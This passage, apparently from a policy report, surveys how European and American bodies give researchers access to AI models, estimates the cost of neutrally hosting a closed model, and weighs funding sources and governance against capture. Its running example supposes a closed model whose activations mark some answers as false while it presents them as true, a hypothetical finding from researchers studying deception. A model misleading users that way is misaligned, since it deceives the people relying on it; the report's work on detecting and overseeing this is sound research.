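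The support described for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a newer EU scheme, does not include access to closed models, although the scheme sounds closer to a broker. RAISE is a "virtual institute" for both AI in science and the science of AI, and the second includes work on a detector of false statements. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* describes €600 million for computing time at planned "AI Gigafactories", along with help with data and training. RAISE was still in its pilot phase on 31 August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting scientists to advise on its direction, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

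Some European centres host models. LUMI, one of the EuroHPC supercomputers, runs the Aitta service for everyone with an active LUMI project. According to LUMI's *Aitta Inference Service*, the researcher sends a prompt through an API, and Aitta finds the processors, loads an open-weight model and returns the answer. Aitta reserves only two of LUMI's nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer). If users request more models than those two nodes can hold, the extra models wait in the same queue as every other job.

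LUMI lists automated evaluation among the uses of Aitta, so the detector team could run its statements through several models there. The team couldn't train its probe there, because the service returns answers but not activations. LUMI is clear about liability, which Lavinda found vague in many American schemes. It supplies the models "as-is", adds no safeguards and holds users responsible for what they do. PCSS, a Polish supercomputing centre, also offers language models through an API, at first mainly to researchers and now to companies too.

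### From a Swiss project to a running experiment

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, part of ETH Zurich, runs a supercomputer called Alps. *Apertus* (2025) ranks it among the ten most powerful in the world. In 2026 CSCS opened a service that lets all its users query hosted models. Suppose that the detector team works at a Swiss university and wants to use it. CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service* sets out the steps:

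1. The team gets a CSCS project through an open call for proposals, a partnership or a scheme called cscs2go. The project comes with a budget of node hours.
2. The project's leader opens a ticket with the service desk and states how many node hours to convert into credits for the model service. At the rate of 1 July 2026, 2,000 node hours were worth 2,000 × CHF 2.69 = CHF 5,380.
3. Any member of the team can then create an API key, set a limit on its spending and restrict it to particular models.
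4. The team sends its first statement to a model and gets an answer.

Groups in the Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind the centre's own model, can convert their hours themselves without a ticket. For everyone else, the first step is probably the slowest, since the others are routine administration.

CSCS doesn't record prompts or answers, and the data stay on machines it controls. The team can therefore keep its test statements from the developers of the models it queries, as long as it trusts CSCS. An enclave would keep the statements equally secret and require less trust, but it isn't needed here because the developers have already released their weights publicly.

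*Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre built the service and its early experience of running it. In early 2026, the 70-billion-parameter model took an average of 5.84 seconds to answer. At that speed, 10,000 statements sent one at a time would take about 16 hours. The team could shorten this by sending many at once or asking for one-word answers.

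The vetting process reported for CSCS applies to models. When someone requests a new model, CSCS works out how much computing it needs and what each token will cost. The assessment, as described, doesn't consider what a dishonest user might do with the model. That seems sensible for open-weight models, as it does at NDIF.

By late November 2026 the service listed nine models, all open-weight, counting the "thinking" settings of the Swiss models separately. CSCS had removed five others since October, including both models from the first Swiss release. This turnover is a problem for research. A team that ran half its experiments on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, before 16 November would have had to repeat them on GLM-5.3 or run the older model elsewhere. The older model's weights are still public, so other researchers can check the published result, but not through the same service.

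The hosted service meets only part of the team's needs. It returns answers as text, with the models' usual refusals, and users can't run their own version of a model on it. For request (b), the team would instead use its remaining node hours on Alps directly. This is manageable because a model with 70 billion parameters fits easily on one node. The model takes about 140 gigabytes, and a node with NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips has four GPUs with 96 gigabytes each.

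It is also cheap. In the tests of NDIF, a private machine with four H100s took 1.99 seconds to patch activations for 32 sentences in a model of this size. At that speed, 10,000 statements would take

(10,000 / 32) × 1.99 s ≈ 622 s,

or a little over ten minutes. With the time to load the model, that comes to about half a Swiss franc at the July rate. A real project would repeat the run many times, for different layers and different sets of statements, but even 1,000 runs would cost only about CHF 500. Computing time is not what stands between this team and its experiment.

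The software shouldn't be an obstacle either. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that Swiss AI researchers wanted to be able to change the software "down to the driver level", a much lower level than a probe requires. The team could install NNsight and write the same experiment it would send to NDIF, and it could also fine-tune the model for request (c). Conciatore and colleagues were still exploring a simpler fine-tuning service, in which a user would pick a base model from a catalogue and upload examples. They expect experts to keep running their own jobs.

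CSCS also offers "sandboxes", isolated spaces where a group can run its own software for long periods. Early users built chatbots and coding assistants in them. A sandbox would probably also suit a shared service like NDIF, which would give Swiss researchers access to a hosted model's activations as well as its answers.

### Trusted environments for someone else's secrets

CSCS is developing a Trusted Computing Environment, a more protected arrangement for medical research. A hospital or university gets its own cluster of machines, cut off from the centre's other users. The institution holds the encryption keys and runs all the software, including any models. CSCS supplies the machines, storage and network, and is not supposed to be able to read the data. An outside assessment was still pending when Conciatore and colleagues wrote, and they don't consider the arrangement ready for regular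 use with sensitive data until it passes that assessment.

Hosting a closed model's weights would be a new use for this design, and one it doesn't quite fit. The design separates one tenant from the centre, but a study of a closed model has to keep two parties' secrets from each other. If the developer were the tenant, it would control the software and could read the detector team's statements. If the university were the tenant, it would hold a readable copy of the weights.

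The stated requirement is also narrower than the protection an enclave is meant to provide. CSCS must have no access to data "at rest or in transit", meaning stored or moving over a network. An enclave also protects data in memory, where a running model keeps its weights. A developer would probably want both enclaves inside the isolated cluster and a limit on what could leave it. CSCS could rehearse this setup with its own open model, since nobody would lose anything if the weights leaked.

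### Closed models through German computing centres

GWDG, the computing centre owned by the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, provides access to closed models. GWDG's *Commercial Models* lists two generations of OpenAI's GPT and three of Anthropic's Claude models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. Institutes can get API access through Microsoft's cloud. GWDG also arranges Claude Enterprise accounts for its two owners.

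To use the API, a researcher's institute must be registered with GWDG and agree to pay. GWDG then issues keys and invoices the institute monthly. The initial €100 budget only triggers warning emails, and charges continue past it, so users need to watch their spending. Because the institute has to agree before anyone gets a key, a stalled approval like Lavinda's is less likely.

GWDG is a broker in a commercial sense. It handles contracts, accounts and bills, and passes on the developers' charges, so unlike NAIRR's credits, it doesn't subsidise research. The detector team would still get only the kind of access that NAIRR's credits buy.

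The team would also have to show its statements to outside companies. GWDG's contract for access through Microsoft forbids training on its users' data, but the version of the API that GWDG describes keeps responses for 30 days by default. GWDG also warns that American authorities could demand data from American providers, and it advises against sending anything sensitive. GWDG contradicts itself about Claude Enterprise, warning in one passage that no contract stops Anthropic from training on users' input but saying in another that Anthropic's standard data agreement applies and that the company doesn't currently train on such data. A team with secret test questions should find out which is correct before sending any.

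GWDG's *Chat AI*, a web interface, offers "anonymized access" to commercial models, which could help researchers stay independent. A developer that can't see who is asking would find it hard to single out a critic's account, and researchers who fear losing theirs might value this. However, GWDG's *SAIA (API Management)* says the external OpenAI models are "not generally available" through the centre's own API, and typing 10,000 statements into a chat window isn't practical.

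GWDG's API serves open-weight models, but not for large volumes of requests. An example key in its documentation allows 3,000 requests a month. At that rate, the detector team would finish its statements in the fourth month. GWDG advises anyone with thousands of queries to run the model on its supercomputer instead.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), also in Germany, has a similar arrangement. It runs models on its own machines and also offers its members OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. There may well be other such institutions, since a university that already buys email and office software for its staff can buy model access in much the same way.

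### Why public centres stop at open weights

The table gives each body's most recent position. "Own copy" means a team can study the internals of an open-weight model it loads itself, but not those of a model it reaches through a hosted service.

| Body | Supplies computing? | Hosts models? | Allows work on internals? | Brokers closed models? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR (UK) | Yes | No | Own copy | Not on its supercomputers | September 2026 |
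| EuroHPC call for scientists (EU) | Yes | At some centres | Own copy | No | 2026 |
| RAISE (EU) | Planned | None announced | Not yet | None announced | August 2026 |
| LUMI (EU) | Yes | Open-weight | Own copy | No | November 2026 |
| CSCS (Switzerland) | Yes | Open-weight | Own copy | No | November 2026 |
| GWDG (Germany) | Yes | Open-weight | Own copy | Yes, as ordinary paid access | September 2026 or later |

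These bodies mostly allocate resources they own. A supercomputing centre has processors and a procedure for sharing them, and it can load an open-weight model without negotiating with anyone. Even where these centres host models, hosting is a small part of their work. In early 2026, CSCS used about a dozen of the more than 2,500 nodes in its Alps supercomputer, or roughly 0.5%, for its new platform of sandboxes and hosted models.

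The funders also have in mind researchers who use AI models rather than study them. The British call is for science done with AI, and the European one is for research that relies on AI models "as part of their research workflow". A chemist who wants a model to suggest new materials needs it to be good and available but has little reason to care about its activations, so the centres hear few complaints about a service that doesn't return them.

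Some governments also fund public AI infrastructure to reduce their dependence on American companies. Conciatore and colleagues describe governments that want control over the computing and information their countries depend on. A centre that resold access to GPT-6 would increase the dependence its government funded it to reduce, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that such access can disappear overnight. For the same reason, a European government might welcome a deposit of closed weights in Europe, but the developer would have to agree, and the US government might have to as well.

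The centres already have many of the tools that a broker needs. They check who their users are, review projects, set quotas and revoke keys. The CSCS gateway can also limit each project to particular models. GWDG's experience suggests that adding closed models to such a system is mainly a matter of contracts. Deeper access would require a different contract, and none of these centres has announced one.

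### Publicly funded open models

A country can also fund its own model and publish it, so that researchers don't need a broker. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained on the Alps supercomputer. The first version came out in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and accepts images and sound as well as text.

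Most open-weight developers publish little beyond the weights. The Apertus team also released its training code and recipes, snapshots from different stages of training, and the principles that guide the model's behaviour, and anyone can download the data the model was trained on. This amounts to AL3, the deepest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Researchers must agree to an acceptable-use policy on Hugging Face to get the final models, but no committee reviews their projects.

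Some of this is better for the detector team than anything a broker could arrange. The team could search the training data for its own test statements to find out whether the model had memorised them. It could use the snapshots, like the checkpoints on NDIF, to see when the internal pattern for falsehood appears and whether the later stages of training change it. Users can also switch the model's written reasoning on and off without changing the weights, so the team could check whether the probe works equally well in both modes.

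CSCS helped build Apertus, so it isn't a neutral host for the model. That matters much less than it would for a closed model, because a researcher who doubted the centre's version could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

The weakness of the approach is capability. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, which are some months behind the best closed models. Consistent with this, the centre recommends Apertus for general use but uses GLM-5.3-Flash in its instructions for setting up coding assistants. Size is part of the difference, since even the larger Apertus has less than a tenth as many parameters as GLM-5.1, the open-weight model in the Tinfoil tests.

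How much this matters depends on the research question. Apertus may be a better subject than a closed model with its activations exposed if the team wants to know how language models come to represent false statements, because the team can trace what it finds back to the training data. But studying Apertus won't show whether Claude or GPT-6 misleads its users. The probe might also fail on a stronger model for reasons that would never show up in a weaker one, for example if the stronger model could work out that it was being tested and behave differently. More public money would improve Apertus, but it would still be a different model from the one whose maker people are worried about.

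## Who pays for an intermediary

An intermediary has to pay for staff who vet and support researchers, hardware to run models, security, and sometimes access to the models. Few existing institutions pay for all four. GWDG passes the developers' charges on to its users, NAIRR receives donated API credits, and NDIF hosts models whose weights are free. An intermediary's small budget may therefore only mean that someone else is paying for the expensive parts.

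### What the known grants cover

NDIF started with a $9 million grant to Northeastern University. The grant didn't have to cover the purchase of a supercomputer because NSF planned for NDIF to use DeltaAI, which was already in the agency's computing portfolio. A group that started without a machine would need more money.

The award for the NAIRR Operations Center is larger, at $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year, but it comes with tighter limits. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, lists three things that the center may not use the money for:

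- carrying out research projects itself;
- buying or running the hardware "or other cyberinfrastructure resources" that researchers use for their projects;
- running competitions to select and fund new resources for NAIRR.

The second item probably rules out buying API credits too. The center may run some supporting hardware, but most of the money will presumably go to staff and the national portal. The award doesn't cover all of NAIRR's administration, because NSF separately funds the teams that run the pilot and expects the center to work with them at first.

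A rough calculation shows how much it costs to organise access. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch, which is about 360 a year. If the center served the same number, its budget would come to

$7,000,000 / 360 ≈ $19,400 per team.

NAIRR's trainers praised a sample request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits. On these figures, organising access costs more than the credits themselves, although the center must also build a portal and may serve many more teams. Buying $16,000 of credits for each of the 360 teams would cost another $5.8 million a year, which helps explain why NAIRR relies on donations.

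Running hardware is a separate expense. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Bridges-2* reports two NSF grants, totaling just under $4 million, to run that supercomputer for two more years, including power, space and network maintenance. That is about $2 million a year, excluding the purchase price, for a machine that supports more than 1,500 projects.

### NAIRR's budget for 2026

The best figure for NAIRR's budget in the 2026 fiscal year is $30 million. The Senate's appropriations committee proposed that amount for the pilot in July 2025, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The University of Colorado's *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026) gives the same amount for the bill that the House passed on 8 January 2026. The bill became law on 23 January, according to the National Academies'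 *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems*.

NSF's AI spending plans for 2026 and 2027 don't give a separate figure for NAIRR. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its 2026 request, NSF asked for $655.23 million for all its AI work and promised to continue the NAIRR pilot. The AI chapter of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests the same total, down from $965.18 million in 2025, and lists the 2026 total as still to be determined. In that chapter, NSF also promises to take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage.

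NAIRR's $30 million is less than 5% of the $655 million. It is also separate from two other NSF sums that could be mistaken for NAIRR's budget. Skinner reports that NSF awarded $400 million over four years for 20 "AI-programmable cloud laboratories", which NSF's 2027 request describes in the same paragraph as NAIRR. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional AI infrastructure hubs.

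Government testing has a similar budget. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed at least $55 million in 2026 to AI work at NIST, the parent of CAISI. That is nearly twice NAIRR's amount, but CAISI shares it with NIST's other AI work.

### Hosting a trillion-parameter model for a year

None of these grants pays for a neutral host for a closed model, so the cost of one has to be estimated. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights. Sixteen NVIDIA H200 GPUs have 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves a little for activations. Running all 16 for the 8,760 hours in a year would take 140,160 GPU-hours.

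The budget below assumes that a GPU costs $4 an hour to rent and an employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. These figures and the other sums are guesses. The last column shows what the same service would cost for an open-weight model, which doesn't need guarding.

| Item | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GPUs to run the model | $560,640 | $560,640 |
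| 8 GPUs for researchers' own analysis | $280,320 | None |
| Storage and network | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Two engineers | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Vetting and user support (two people, or one) | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Security monitoring, day and night (five people) | $1,000,000 | None |
| Security audits and legal work | $400,000 | None |
| Fee to the developer | None | None |
| **Total** | **$3,140,960** | **$1,260,640** |

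The extra GPUs are needed because a strict download limit forces researchers to analyse their data at the host. Round-the-clock monitoring requires five people because covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and people take holidays.

On these assumptions, hosting a closed model costs about two and a half times as much as hosting an open one. NDIF's $9 million would cover the closed model for just under three years, or the open one for about seven. Hosting the closed model would use 45% of the NAIRR Operations Center's annual budget, if the center were allowed to spend it on hosting.

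The price of GPUs matters less than one might expect. If it doubled to $8 an hour, the total for the closed model would rise by only 27%. The real price could also be much lower on a public machine. Six of the four-GPU nodes at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre could hold the model. At the centre's July rate, a year on them would cost

6 × 8,760 × CHF 2.69 ≈ CHF 141,000.

That is far below the $560,640 in the table, though a rate for academic users may not cover what the machine cost to buy.

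Salaries are the largest expense, at $1.8 million of the $3.1 million total. This favours a host that serves several developers. Two more models of the same size would need 32 more GPUs, at about $1.1 million a year, but the same staff could perhaps run all three. The total would then be about $4.3 million, or $1.4 million per model. Developers might object, because the same administrators would have access to three companies' weights.

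The budget leaves out insurance, which could cost as much as everything else. If the premium were 1% a year, $300 million of cover against a leak would cost $3 million annually. A cautious insurer might charge more or refuse to offer cover.

### Priced out at the top

In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, said that NSF would be "priced out of" some capabilities at "the very highest end". According to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she wants researchers to have broad access "one level down", close enough to the top that someone with a new idea has a path to testing it at a larger scale.

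Her remark applies better to training a leading model than to studying one. A year of hosting in the example costs about 0.5% of what NSF requested for AI in 2027, so the agency could afford it if a developer agreed. It might not be able to afford a much bigger model. One with ten trillion parameters would need about 144 H200s, and the total for a closed model would rise to about $7.6 million, more than the Operations Center receives in a year. Rounding the weights to one byte each would roughly halve the number of GPUs.

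Working one level down also doesn't help a team whose question is about one particular new model.

### Annual grants

Public grants pay for both of the American institutions above and can cover salaries and security, but they depend on yearly decisions by politicians. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's main research account by 58.4%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress refused. It cut NSF as a whole by 3.4% and barred the agency from reducing any directorate's budget by more than 5%, according to the University of Colorado's summary.

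A president can sometimes cancel funding that Congress has approved. In 2025 President Trump cancelled $234 million for NSF's large research facilities (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress had labelled it emergency funding, and he decided the need was not an emergency. An ordinary grant would probably be harder to cancel this way.

NAIRR also came close to ending. Its pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), about eight months before NSF announced the award for a permanent center. The five-year award is more secure, but NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months, and continued funding depends on the agency's priorities and available money. A developer that deposited its weights with a host funded on similar terms would want to know who would guard or delete them if the funding stopped.

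### Gifts in kind

Gifts like those from NAIRR's partners can be worth a lot, and API credits normally cost a developer less than their face value because it charges more for a query than it spends answering it. But an intermediary can't use credits to pay staff such as security guards. Donors can also stop giving, and NAIRR's catalogue has already listed several cloud resources as paused.

Companies contribute more to projects that serve their business interests. NSF put $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. NVIDIA's share may include hardware as well as cash. The project gives researchers models they can study without a broker, and it suits NVIDIA, which sells chips across the industry. A developer of closed models has less to gain from paying outsiders to examine its product.

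### Philanthropy

A foundation could pay for what gifts of credits don't cover, and it could decide faster than Congress. Hosting one closed model costs about $3 million a year, which a large foundation could afford. The UK's Alignment Project, which charities helped fund, is only a partial example because it is mainly a research fund. There is no well-known case of a foundation paying to run a host or clearinghouse for closed models.

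Philanthropic grants may not sustain an intermediary, because a foundation that is happy to start a service may be reluctant to keep paying for it years later. Philanthropy would suit a trial with one model and a fixed end date, after which the host deletes the weights.

### A levy on developers

A levy would make developers pay whether or not they wanted outsiders to study their models. No such levy on AI developers appears to exist, but NSF already runs a programme funded in a similar way. American employers pay fees when they petition for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, and part of the money funds scholarships for science and engineering students. NSF's 2027 budget request puts the scholarship programme at $112.85 million, almost four times what NAIRR received in 2026.

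A levy on AI developers' revenue could be set at a tiny rate. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million a year, enough for three separate closed-model hosts at the estimated cost. Congress could exempt small companies to avoid discouraging them from entering the market. But Congress would still have to pass a law that the largest companies might oppose, and it could later divert the money to something else.

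A voluntary fee would be easier to set up, since developers could simply pay a host to keep their models. But a developer could stop paying by taking its model back, so the host's income would be little more secure than a gift.

| Source of money | Stability | Scale | Who can stop it | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual public grants | Awards last years but depend on yearly budgets | $7 million a year for the Operations Center | Congress, the president or the agency | NAIRR Operations Center, NDIF |
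| Gifts in kind | Weak | Potentially tens of millions, but only in what the donor supplies | The donor | Credits from NAIRR's partners |
| Philanthropy | Good until the grant ends | £27 million for the Alignment Project, with governments and companies | The foundation | Alignment Project, in part |
| Levy on developers | Good once it is law | $112.85 million requested from visa fees | Congress, by changing the law | None for AI; visa fees fund scholarships |

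The funding sources suit different costs. Gifts can supply the queries for request (a). Request (b) needs engineers and security staff for as long as the weights are on the host's machines, and a public grant or a levy is a better way to pay them. Without a levy, the most realistic start would be a multi-year grant for staff, with enough money set aside from the outset to shut the service down safely.

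## Control, conflicts of interest and capture

Whoever pays for an intermediary or supplies it with models can influence what it does. An intermediary is captured when it drifts towards serving those who fund, supply or direct it instead of its stated purpose. A conflict of interest only gives a person or organisation a reason to decide badly. Conflicts are easy to document because they appear in contracts and staff lists, but establishing capture requires showing that they changed the intermediary's decisions. There is no well-known case of an AI access intermediary turning down a sound project to please a developer, but most of these institutions are only a few years old, and such a refusal would probably leave no public trace.

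### How an intermediary drifts

A supplier can narrow research by attaching a topic to its gift. When the intermediary advertises the gift on those terms, researchers who want the model may write proposals to fit, and after a few years most of the published work on that model could concern the supplier's chosen subject. Anthropic reserved its NAIRR pledge for climate projects, but it is unknown whether applicants changed their questions to fit. Such limits aren't necessarily self-serving, since OpenAI's terms invite safety research that might embarrass it.

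Donations may soon matter more. The House version of the CREATE AI Act would fund NAIRR from donations by agencies and companies instead of new federal appropriations, according to MeriTalk. The bill had passed the full committee by 22 June 2026 (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a separate draft that would let NAIRR accept cash, services and personal property. Unconditional cash would reduce donors' influence over research topics, because NAIRR could use it to buy access to any developer's models.

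A supplier can also withdraw its model, so an intermediary that has built its service around one developer's model has a reason not to offend that developer, even if the developer never makes a threat. Suppliers do withdraw, as the paused cloud resources in NAIRR's catalogue and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show. Nothing suggests that either was a response to a researcher's findings, so retaliation is only a fear at this point. NDIF is largely safe from such retaliation because developers can't recall copies of the open models it hosts.

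Staff face a more personal pressure, because a tester who gets early access to one model wants to be invited to test the next, and a harsh report might lose them the invitation. Access depends on the developers, since the government institutes' agreements with them are voluntary and OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the teams that assess its models. Louise Marie Hurel, who led the access framework that Google supported, writes in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. This is some indirect evidence that developers prefer examiners with little power over them. It is unknown whether any tester has softened a report to keep access, and self-censorship would be hard to detect even from inside the institution.

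Developers also help to define the testers' job. Hurel and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming that developers' own evaluations are sound, testing safety claims with independent methods, and adding to developers' capacity. These functions leave little room for researchers to pursue questions that no developer has thought of, although an assessor could find something damaging while performing any of them.

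In a small field, the same people may design, supply and run an intermediary. According to NSF, the task force that designed NAIRR included Dan Stanzione, head of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). TACC now helps run the NAIRR Operations Center, and Bruch quotes Stanzione as saying that another TACC-led facility will provide computing and data that NAIRR's users need. The task force also included the head of the Allen Institute for AI and a vice president of Google Cloud, and both organisations later contributed resources. One of the task force's co-chairs directed the NSF office that now oversees the Operations Center.

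These overlaps are weak evidence of capture, because few American institutions could run such a center and NSF chose this one through a competition. NSF also barred the center from running the competitions that select and fund NAIRR's resources, so TACC will not judge its own bids in them. The center may still take over deciding which researchers get time on which machines, including its partners' machines. The NSF call gives it 12 months to submit a plan for that work.

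### When a new government takes over

The best-documented influence on these institutions comes from the state. Hurel and colleagues report that the mandate of CAISI, the American institute, shifted towards national security in 2025, the year President Trump returned to office. Its tasks now include looking for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. A study of whether an American model misleads American users would fit this mandate less well than a study of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model.

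Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. RUSI cites the new name as a sign that the institute has moved from safety towards security. The institute's work suggests a smaller change, because it launched the Alignment Project five months later and still studies how AI affects people's emotions.

NAIRR has continued under President Trump, but its goals have changed. The NAIRR Task Force (2023), which reported under President Biden, set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It wanted the operator to build diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility into every part of NAIRR. NSF's September 2025 call kept the innovation and capacity goals, replaced the diversity goal with one of training a larger workforce, and reworded "trustworthy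 AI" as "AI interpretability, security, and trust". It also presented the Operations Center as a recommendation of Trump's AI Action Plan. The center's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that the center is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

The detector team lost little in this change, since interpretability is now an explicit goal. Researchers at poorer universities lost more, because the old goals gave them a claim to priority and the new ones don't.

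An elected government is entitled to change what a public body works on, and when it does so openly, people can see and object to the new purpose. An institute would be captured if it kept its published purpose while its officials quietly refused projects that might embarrass a favoured company. Hurel objects mainly to secrecy, because nobody outside the government can check the classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order. She contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are set out in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act.

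Governments can also influence an intermediary through its suppliers. Hurel argues that without shared standards, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. The US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military uses of its models, and she thinks a company in that position has little leverage to refuse requests. An intermediary that uses such a company's models could lose access to them over a dispute that doesn't involve it.

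### Who should decide what

A charter can limit drift by giving each decision to someone who doesn't benefit from getting it wrong. One possible division is:

| Decision | Who decides | The developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a team | The intermediary | Objects within a set time, with reasons |
| Level of access | The intermediary, from a published list | Chooses in advance which levels to offer |
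| Stopping a project | An independent panel | Can pause access briefly in an emergency |
| Publishing results | The researchers | Comments, and asks for the removal of details that would help someone copy or attack the model |
| Disclosing a dangerous finding | The intermediary, under rules agreed in advance | Gets the report immediately and fixes the flaw |

Existing institutions often leave some of the vetting of users to the lead researcher. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates supercomputer time, makes lead researchers responsible for vetting everyone they add to a project and for removing anyone who no longer qualifies. This works well enough for ordinary computing, but it would be a poor safeguard for a model that refuses fewer requests, because a professor who wants the experiment done has a reason to vet a promising student less carefully.

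Deciding who should set the level of access is harder. The developer knows its model's weaknesses better than anyone and would suffer most from a leak, but it could also block an unwelcome study by offering too little access. If the developer has to decide which levels to offer before it knows who will apply, it can protect its weights without singling out a critic.

Disclosure needs the most care, because telling a government about a flaw can have large consequences, as it did for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic and the White House then began working on a framework for judging the severity of such flaws, according to RUSI. A research team that reported a similar flaw might lose its own access as a result, which would give other teams a reason to keep quiet. The intermediary, developers and government would do better to agree on a severity scale before anyone has a finding to report. The most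 dangerous findings could then go to the developer and a public body at once, and lesser ones to the developer alone, with a date after which the team could publish either way.

### A developer asks for a suspension

Suppose the detector team is studying a closed model on a neutral host. Its probe suggests that in 12% of a set of wrong answers, the model's activations represented the statement as false while the model presented it as true. The team sends the developer a draft of its paper. Two days later the developer asks the host to suspend the team, arguing that the team's downloads of activations could help someone reconstruct the weights.

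The developer may be both embarrassed and sincerely worried, so trying to guess its motive won't settle the dispute. The host's logs are more useful. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, the team needed 328 megabytes of activations, while the weights took up 2 terabytes:

328 MB / 2,000,000 MB ≈ 0.016%.

If the logs show a total close to that, the team cannot have copied the model, although it might have learned something about one layer. If they show thousands of times as much, the developer has a serious case. What happens next depends on the charter:

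| Charter | Who rules on the request | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may withdraw access at any time | The developer | The team loses access the same day, and nobody checks the logs |
| The host's director decides, and the developer renews its agreement every year | The director | A "temporary" suspension with no end date, because the director also wants next year's model |
| The developer may pause access for three days, and a panel then has 14 days to rule | The panel, with the logs | The team resumes work within 17 days unless the evidence supports the developer |
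| A government institute runs the host and treats the evidence as classified | Officials | The team can't answer the evidence, and outsiders can't tell a sound decision from a favour |

To illustrate the panel's value, suppose that developers make ten such requests a year, two involve real threats, and each project has six months left. If every request succeeds automatically, the eight sound projects lose a total of 48 months of access. With a panel that judges correctly, they lose at most 17 days each, or 136 days in total (about four and a half months), and the host still stops both dangerous projects. If the host ignored every request, the sound projects would lose no access, but the two dangerous ones would continue.

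The charter also has to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the suspension continues, the developer gains by handing over its evidence late. If full access returns automatically, a slow panel could let a theft continue. A better default would be to let the team return with downloads blocked. It could still train and test its probe on the host's machines, but the host would release only short summaries. This would address the developer's stated worry, which is about downloads, with little disruption to the research.

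A team should be able to publish results it already has regardless of the dispute, except for details that the panel finds would help someone copy or attack the model. If the charter required a team to be in good standing to publish, the developer could delay any paper by asking for a suspension.

Even the best of these charters can't make the developer supply its next model. If the panel rules against a developer, the developer can leave when its agreement expires.

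### NAIRR's rules on paper

NAIRR's governance has become simpler since the Task Force's blueprint. A bill now before the Senate would change it again. PRIA's *CREATE AI Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking website, summarises its main provisions.

| Remedy | Task Force blueprint, 2023 | NSF call, 2025 | Senate bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Four advisory boards with six to eight members each | A forum of users with an elected board; NSF may add an advisory board | One advisory committee |
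| Outside review | An independent evaluator | NSF reviews the center after 24 months and may add an evaluator | The advisory committee assesses NAIRR |
| Complaints | The Ethics Advisory Board | No named body | None in the summary |
| Public record | A registry of projects and annual reports on why resources were added or dropped | Usage figures and project abstracts on the portal | An annual progress report |

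The original CREATE AI Act also provided for a periodic independent assessment, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). The new Senate bill would exempt its advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that normally requires such committees to have balanced membership and hold open meetings. This would let NSF set up the committee faster but make it harder for outsiders to see who influenced its advice.

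The 2025 design is better than the blueprint in one way. The NAIRR Task Force would have let the operator choose the members of its own advisory boards, which would have reported to the operator's managers. Under the NSF call, users elect the chair and board of a user forum that is independent of the center. But companies that donate resources have a separate forum, which NSF attends, and they give feedback to both NSF and the center, while the user forum reports only to the center. A donor with a complaint about a research team would therefore have a more direct route to NSF than the team would.

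The center can still write better rules than those in the funding call. It could name someone to hear disputes like the detector team's in its detailed operations plan, which is due three months after the award, or around December 2026.

NDIF is organised more simply. Northeastern leads it, and a network of 63 universities and colleges helps build its community of users. It operates under a single NSF grant, which makes it dependent on NSF but not on developers. If NDIF added a closed model, it would also depend on that model's developer, and Northeastern would have to agree with the developer on who makes each of the five decisions.

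Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and AVERI depend on the terms they negotiate with each developer. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it evaluate models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. But RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" without defining the term. A developer can therefore still argue about how much access a test requires.

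### What the remedies cost

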